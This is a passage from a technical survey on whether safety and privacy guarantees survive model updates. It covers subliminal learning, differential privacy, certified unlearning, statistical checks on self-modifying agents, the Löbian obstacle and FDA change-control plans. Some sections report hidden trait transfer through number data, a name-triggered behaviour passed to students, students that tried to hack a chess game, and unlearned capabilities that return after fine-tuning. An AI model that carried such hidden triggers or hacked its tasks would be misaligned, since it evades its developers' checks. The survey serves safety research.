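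In an early language-model experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a preference for owls also did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In October 2026, however, Tang, Anand and Paulo reported in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer occurred between small open models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. They trained student models on number sequences from teachers that favoured a particular animal. The table counts the students that gave this animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the last column gives the median rise in probability among those students.

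| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two model families | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point therefore makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary for it. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

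Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on training adapters rather than all the weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, and in 13% with no system prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no effect when all the weights were trained, in three larger models, or with plain gradient descent. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent, so neither choice rules it out.

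A student model can pick up more serious traits from its teacher than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student trained on number sequences with no names and no French, yet answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none of the prompts with men's names. In another test, students that trained on numbers from a cheating teacher tried to hack a chess game in 58% of episodes, compared with 11% for the original model. Checking that every training example meets a specification therefore doesn't prove that the student will meet it.

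### Privacy survives later processing

*Differential privacy* is a guarantee that even hidden signals can't break. It belongs with the properties that depend on how someone trained the model, and it requires training to be partly random. A training method A has a privacy budget of ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of models,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S).

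This ε has nothing to do with the student's error above. A common variant adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side.

For example, suppose a model's only weight is the mean of 100 people's answers, each between 0 and 1. Changing one answer moves the mean by at most 0.01. If we add noise z with a density proportional to e^(−|z|/0.01), changing one answer multiplies the density of any final weight by at most e, so the budget is 1. Someone who at first thinks D and D′ are equally likely can be at most 73% sure which one we used after seeing the weight.

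Now let U be any update that doesn't use the private data again. For any set S of updated models, let T be the set of models that U turns into members of S. Then

P(U(A(D)) ∈ S) = P(A(D) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ T) = e^ε · P(U(A(D′)) ∈ S).

The updated model has the same privacy budget as the original. If U makes random choices, the inequality holds for each choice and therefore also on average. The proof holds for updates of any size or purpose, so it covers pruning, rounding and even an attacker's fine-tuning. It also covers distillation on public inputs, because everything the student receives from the teacher, subliminal or not, is a function of the private model and public data.

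An update that uses the private data again adds to the privacy budget. If two training stages each have a budget of 1, the total is 2, because the probability of any particular pair of results changes by a factor of at most e × e = e². The observer in the example could then become 88% sure.

| Update to a model with a budget of 1 | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|
| Prune or round the weights without looking at the private data | 1 |
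| Distil on public inputs | 1 |
| Fine-tune with a budget of 1 on the same people's records | 2 |
| Fine-tune with a budget of 1 on other people's records | 1 for each person |
| Average with another model that has a budget of 1 from the same records | 2 |
| Choose which weights to prune by testing on the private records, without noise | no guarantee |

The last row matters because developers often use sample data to decide how to prune or quantize a model. If the samples come from the private records, that step needs its own noise and privacy budget.

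The privacy guarantee also depends on where the noise enters. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) distinguishes noise that affects the weights during training from noise added only afterwards. If the noise is added only afterwards, the guarantee fails once someone can read the weights, so publishing a pruned copy of them would reveal more than the original service did. A student model could still learn from the noisy answers alone, but every new answer from the teacher may use up more of the privacy budget.

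### Certified unlearning

A person may ask a developer to remove their data after training. Retraining without the data would do this, but it often takes too much computation. *Certified unlearning* allows a procedure that needs less computation if its result is statistically close to a retrained model. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) takes its definition from Sekhari and colleagues, who use the same two parameters as differential privacy, ε and δ. In outline, for any set of models, the probability that the unlearned model is in the set is at most e^ε times the probability that the retrained model is, plus δ, and the same holds with the two models exchanged.

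The proof for differential privacy also applies to unlearning if we replace A(D) with the unlearned model and A(D′) with the retrained one. After any later update, the unlearned model is still as close to the retrained one as before. The update can use all the remaining data, since that data is the same in both cases, but using the deleted records again would void the guarantee.

The usual way to make the two models hard to tell apart is to add random noise. If a model has a single weight, known to be within 0.03 of its retrained value, adding noise z with a density proportional to e^(−|z|/0.03) gives a budget of 1. Such a bound is hard to prove for a neural network without retraining it. According to *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025), much of the earlier work assumes a convex loss, which rules out most neural networks. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025)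 avoids this assumption by fine-tuning the model with noise and proving that each noisy step strengthens the guarantee.

*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* instead makes a privacy-protected version of the dataset before training. After unlearning, the deleted records can influence the model only through that version, so the version's privacy guarantee also applies to the model, including after any later fine-tuning on the remaining data.

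The unlearning guarantee covers the deleted records but not information that also appears in other records. If two documents contain the same recipe and the developer deletes only one, both a retrained model and the unlearned model may still be able to reproduce the recipe.

### Unlearning that only hides a capability

Developers of language models often want to remove a capability, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The usual methods train the model until it stops showing the capability. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a few steps of fine-tuning can bring the capability back. This happened even when they trained the model to imitate a reference model that had never been trained on the unwanted information.

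A small network shows how matching outputs can fail in this way. Suppose the network computes a·ReLU(bx), and the unwanted capability is to output 1 when x = 1. The network has this capability when its weights (a, b) are (1, 1). Setting a to 0 makes the output 0 for every input, so no test of its outputs can detect any trace of the capability. But one gradient step of size 1 on the example x = 1 with label 1 restores the weights to (1, 1), because b was still 1. A network with weights (0.01, 0.01) also outputs almost 0, but needs seven such steps to reach an output of 0.96. Two networks with nearly identical outputs can therefore respond differently to the same update. Certified unlearning excludes this because it compares the models' weights as well as their outputs.

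Distillation can help because the student does not inherit the old weights. Lee and colleagues trained students with random starting weights to imitate a model that had undergone unlearning, and the students acquired the wanted behaviour but not the unwanted capability. This is consistent with subliminal learning being strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights. This evidence is empirical, though, and Tang and colleagues later showed that some traits can pass to a student whose starting weights differ from the teacher's.

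Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also propose UNDO, which adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights and then distils the unlearned model into that copy. They report that it made unlearning more robust on a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The copy keeps part of the old weights, so the developer has to test whether the noise was enough by trying to retrain the capability.

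## Testing or proving each update before accepting it

Most of the guarantees so far cover only updates of a particular kind. A developer can instead consider any kind of update, check each one, and keep the old model whenever the check fails. The check can be a statistical test, which occasionally accepts a bad update, or a proof. Requiring a sound proof rules out all bad updates, but also some good ones.

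### Testing on fresh data

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a statistical check for reinforcement learning. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error rate δ, such as 5%. The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to pick one candidate. It then uses the rest once to compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound is below the minimum, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the old policy stays in place.

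The algorithm tests only one candidate because each test adds a chance of error. If it tested two bad candidates and returned either one that passed, it could return a bad candidate with probability up to 2δ.

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to any measure g of undesirable behaviour that a user can estimate from data. A *Seldonian algorithm* a, trained on data D, must satisfy P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. One such algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. In 200 trials it never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common, whereas a standard algorithm often did, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar.

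*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same kind of test to fine-tuned language models, with a bound on the average harmfulness of their responses.

### One error budget for many updates

If each of k tests has a 5% chance of accepting a bad update, the chance of accepting at least one can be as high as 5k%. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) put the limit at 2δ for any number of rounds, where δ is each test's chance of accepting a bad update. Thomas (2017) corrected the limit to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*.

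We can keep the total error probability at 5% over an unlimited series of tests by giving later tests smaller shares of it. If the kth test gets a share of 6/(π²k²), the shares add up to 1, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The first test may then err with probability 3.04% and the tenth with probability 0.0304%. The tests don't have to be independent, but each one's error rate must hold whatever happened in earlier rounds.

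Suppose a model may fail on at most 10% of inputs, and we accept an update if it fails on at most 8% of n fresh samples, which leaves a tolerance of 0.02. By Hoeffding's inequality, an update whose true failure rate is above 10% passes with probability at most e^(−2n × 0.02²). This bound equals the test's permitted error α when n = ln(1/α)/0.0008.

| Test | Permitted error | Fresh samples needed |
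|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 4,400 |
| 10 | 0.0304% | 10,100 |
| 100 | 0.000304% | 15,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000304% | 21,600 |

The first ten tests require about 81,000 samples in total, whereas a certified region requires only one correction for sampling error. The test also rejects most updates with a true failure rate between 8% and 10%, even though these updates meet the requirement.

### Why reused test data misleads

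Testing every update on the same samples is safe if all the updates were chosen before anyone drew the samples. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound. For k models and n samples, the probability that any measured score is off by more than ε is at most 2k·e^(−2ε²n). With 1,000 models and 10,000 samples, every score is within 2.5 percentage points of the truth with 99% confidence.

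The bound fails when later models depend on earlier scores. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so no model can be right more than half the time on new data. A program scores 1,000 random guessers on the same 10,000 samples, reverses the answers of those that scored below 50%, and combines them all by majority vote. The combined model scores about 60% on those samples and 50% on new data, because the scores contained enough information about the labels for the program to fit them without seeing them.

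One remedy is to reveal less about each result. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove guarantees that are stronger when what the tests reveal can be described in fewer bits. Suppose the developer learns only whether each update passed. Then there are at most two possible second updates, four possible third updates, and so on up to 512 possible tenth updates, or 1,023 possible updates in all, including the first. The samples influence which of these the developer proposes only through the pass or fail results. To cover all 1,023 with a 5% chance of error, we need ln(1,023/0.05)/0.0008, or about 12,400 samples. This one set replaces the 81,000 fresh samples, provided that we fix the number of tests at ten in advance and that nobody who proposes updates learns anything else about the samples, even how close an update came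 to passing. Dwork and colleagues also give a method that uses differential privacy to release some scores with added noise.

Reusing test data does not always do visible harm. Thomas and colleagues recommended it in practice because they expected their cautious bounds to outweigh the resulting bias. In their experiments, the algorithm wrongly declared a policy safe less than 0.6% of the time, below the permitted 5%.

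### Agents that modify themselves

Some programs built on language models propose changes to their own prompts, tools or code, and usually keep a change if it raises their score on a small test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this practice with small models that repeatedly tried changes to their prompts on the same 40 problems. When no real improvement was available, the models still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of these changes brought no gain on new problems, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

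ZayxShawn's alternative is a betting test. It starts with a wealth of 1 and counts only problems that exactly one of the two versions solves. The wealth grows by half when the new version is right and shrinks by half when the old one is. The program can check after every problem and adopt the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better, the wealth doesn't grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. That limit applies to each proposal separately, so the program could still adopt about five out of 100 useless proposals.

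*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) divides one error budget across the whole series of tests. On test k, the program adopts a change only if the wealth reaches 1/αₖ, where αₖ is that test's share of the budget. With the shares above, the tenth test requires a wealth of about 3,290, which takes at least 20 wins.

In one experiment, a program tuned a numerical integration method over 2,000 simulated runs. Adopting whatever looked better on eight sampled tasks led to at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The shared budget led to none, but it took about nine times as many evaluations. Separate 5% tests also led to none, so the benefit came from the stricter test rather than the shared budget. In a second, synthetic experiment, the budget cut the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes with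 no effect, and it also rejected more of the useful changes.

A fixed budget can eventually stop progress. Suppose no test result is more than C times as likely for a good update as for a useless one. Then a good update passes test k with probability at most Cαₖ, and the expected number of acceptances over an endless series of tests is at most 0.05C. Accepting updates indefinitely therefore requires increasingly strong evidence, which the growing sample sizes in the table provide.

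Three papers from 2026 develop the idea further:

- Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on Wu and colleagues' test. He leaves open whether the guarantee survives when the agent's own behaviour changes the data used to judge it. His live coding experiments left the test out because it took too long.
- Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, require a large enough gain on tasks the agent fails and a small enough change on tasks it already handles. Their rule treats the whole permitted change as a possible loss, which creates a ceiling. If every task simply succeeds or fails, the permitted change is 0.05 and the evaluation errors add up to 0.03, the rule can't certify further improvement once the failure rate falls to about 7.6%.
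- Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, certify scores on a fixed list of tasks, and can require a gain on some tasks and no loss on others. Each round reads the tasks in a new random order. The guarantee relies on this order being random, so the tasks themselves can be reused. In six recorded runs, the method settled every round after reading 19.4% of the scores on average, with no wrong verdict. The guarantee doesn't extend to tasks outside the list.

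### Accepting only proved rewrites

Statistical Gödel machines are named after a design that requires proofs. Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) describes a program that searches for proofs about itself, using axioms about its code, hardware and environment, and about a utility function that scores outcomes. It rewrites itself only when it has proved that doing so now gives a higher expected utility than continuing to search. It may change any part of itself, even the utility function, if the change is provably better under the old utility function. The program therefore preserves a safety property only to the extent that its utility function rewards that property. We could instead require a proof that every rewrite meets a fixed specification.

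*Rice's theorem* limits what such proofs can cover. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none does. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof:

1. Suppose that a program that never gives an output lacks the property, and that some program q has it.
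2. For any program M and input w, write a new program that first runs M on w and then, if that run ends, behaves like q.
3. The new program has the property exactly when M stops on w.
4. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore also decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

If a program that never gives an output has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

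Rice's theorem doesn't cover networks of fixed size, for which the check is NP-hard but possible. It also covers only properties of the function a program computes. Because of this second limit, Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem can't settle in general whether we can decide if a machine has a given trait. For example, the theorem doesn't cover a positive monotonicity margin, which is a property of the weights and can be decided with a single eigenvalue calculation.

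A developer who accepts only rewrites that come with a proof avoids the problem, because checking a proof only means checking that each line follows from earlier ones. But in any sound proof system, some safe rewrites have no proof. Suppose the property is "never outputs a forbidden word". We can find any violation by trying longer and longer runs on more and more inputs. If every safe program had a proof, we could also find that proof by going through all proofs in order of length. Running both searches side by side would then decide the property for every program, which contradicts Rice's theorem. This limit may matter little in practice if whoever writes a rewrite also writes its proof, since they can choose rewrites that are easy to prove safe.

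### Systems built from safe parts

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes avoiding undecidability by building AI systems only from a finite set of operations that have been proved to be aligned. It also proposes guaranteeing that every system stops.

The first idea works only if combining the operations preserves the property. Suppose each operation must give an output of at most 1 whenever its input is at most 0. The operation x → x + 1 meets this requirement, but applying it twice turns 0 into 2. A requirement such as "inputs between 0 and 1 give outputs between 0 and 1" is preserved, because each output is an allowed input for the next operation. Every system built from such operations is then safe by construction, like the networks whose formulas guarantee a unique solution. Like requiring proofs, the method still excludes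 some safe systems, in this case those that use other operations.

No algorithm can decide whether a program always outputs 0, even if the program is guaranteed to stop. For any program M, consider a program that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped and 0 otherwise. This program always stops, and it outputs 0 for every n exactly when M never stops. An algorithm that could decide "always outputs 0" would therefore also decide whether M ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every M. If there are only finitely many possible inputs, we can decide it by running the program on each one, though there may be far too many to try.

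### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that relies on proofs runs into a further problem when it wants to replace itself with a more capable agent that also relies on them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call this the *Löbian obstacle*:

1. Agent A takes an action only if it has proved in a formal system T that the action is safe.
2. A considers replacing itself with B, which follows the same rule and uses the same T but finds proofs faster.
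3. A can't predict everything B will do, so it needs a general proof that all B's actions will be safe.
4. A can prove that B acts only when T proves the action safe. To conclude that the action really is safe, A needs T to prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every possible action.
5. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T also proves S itself. T would therefore prove every action safe, including harmful ones.

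So if T is sound, A can't approve B in this way, even though B is just as careful as A.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S". Let T' be T plus the assumption that S is false. Then T' proves that T does not prove S, which is equivalent to proving that T' is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, T' is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves S.

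There are several ways around this obstacle, each with a drawback. One is for A to approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, since a strong system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But the system then gets weaker with each replacement, so if A's system starts 100 levels above the weakest one, there can be at most 100 generations of successors.

A second way is to make B safe even if its proofs are wrong. If B has to pass every output through a filter that blocks forbidden words, A can prove from the filter alone that B never outputs one. This works only for specifications simple enough to enforce directly.

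Developers can also keep the checker outside the part the agent can rewrite, as Wu and colleagues do with their statistical test. If the checker verifies the proof behind every action, A doesn't need to prove anything about B. But people then have to trust T themselves, and the agent can never improve the checker.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) replaces proofs with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Its agents use *updateless decision theory*, which means they choose the response they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation. In the simplest version, an agent chooses its responses to all situations at once. If its expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could behave the same way without the modification. However, a powerful agent can't feasibly plan for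 every situation in advance.

A version in which the agent chooses one response at a time must also assume that the agent's choices never work against each other. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for weaker ones. They describe their results as mathematical sketches. Even a complete theorem of this kind would show only that the agent has no reason to change itself, so its original behaviour would still need a separate safety argument.

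### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for approving updates before anyone makes them. It used to approve medical software on the condition that the algorithm stayed fixed. A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer of a device that uses AI agree future changes with the FDA when it first applies to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says that a plan should contain:

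- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. The guidance covers the three main routes to market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to one already on sale, De Novo classification for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application. This version dates from August 2025. It follows a December 2024 version that widened the scope from machine learning to all AI-enabled software, according to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025).

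For example, a plan might allow a manufacturer to retrain a tumour detector on images from new scanners if the retrained detector still finds at least 90% of tumours in a fresh test set. The FDA approves the category of change and the test in advance, and each update must then pass the test. The FDA's approval doesn't prove in advance that the updates will be safe.

If a test allows each new version to be up to 1 percentage point worse than the one before, ten approved updates could lower performance by 10 points. Comparing every version with the original would limit the total loss to 1 point. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) found that this gradual decline, called "bio-creep", was frequent in simulations of simple approval rules. They propose rules that limit the number or proportion of bad approvals.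 But *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such rules control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, and a hospital's patients and equipment change over the years.
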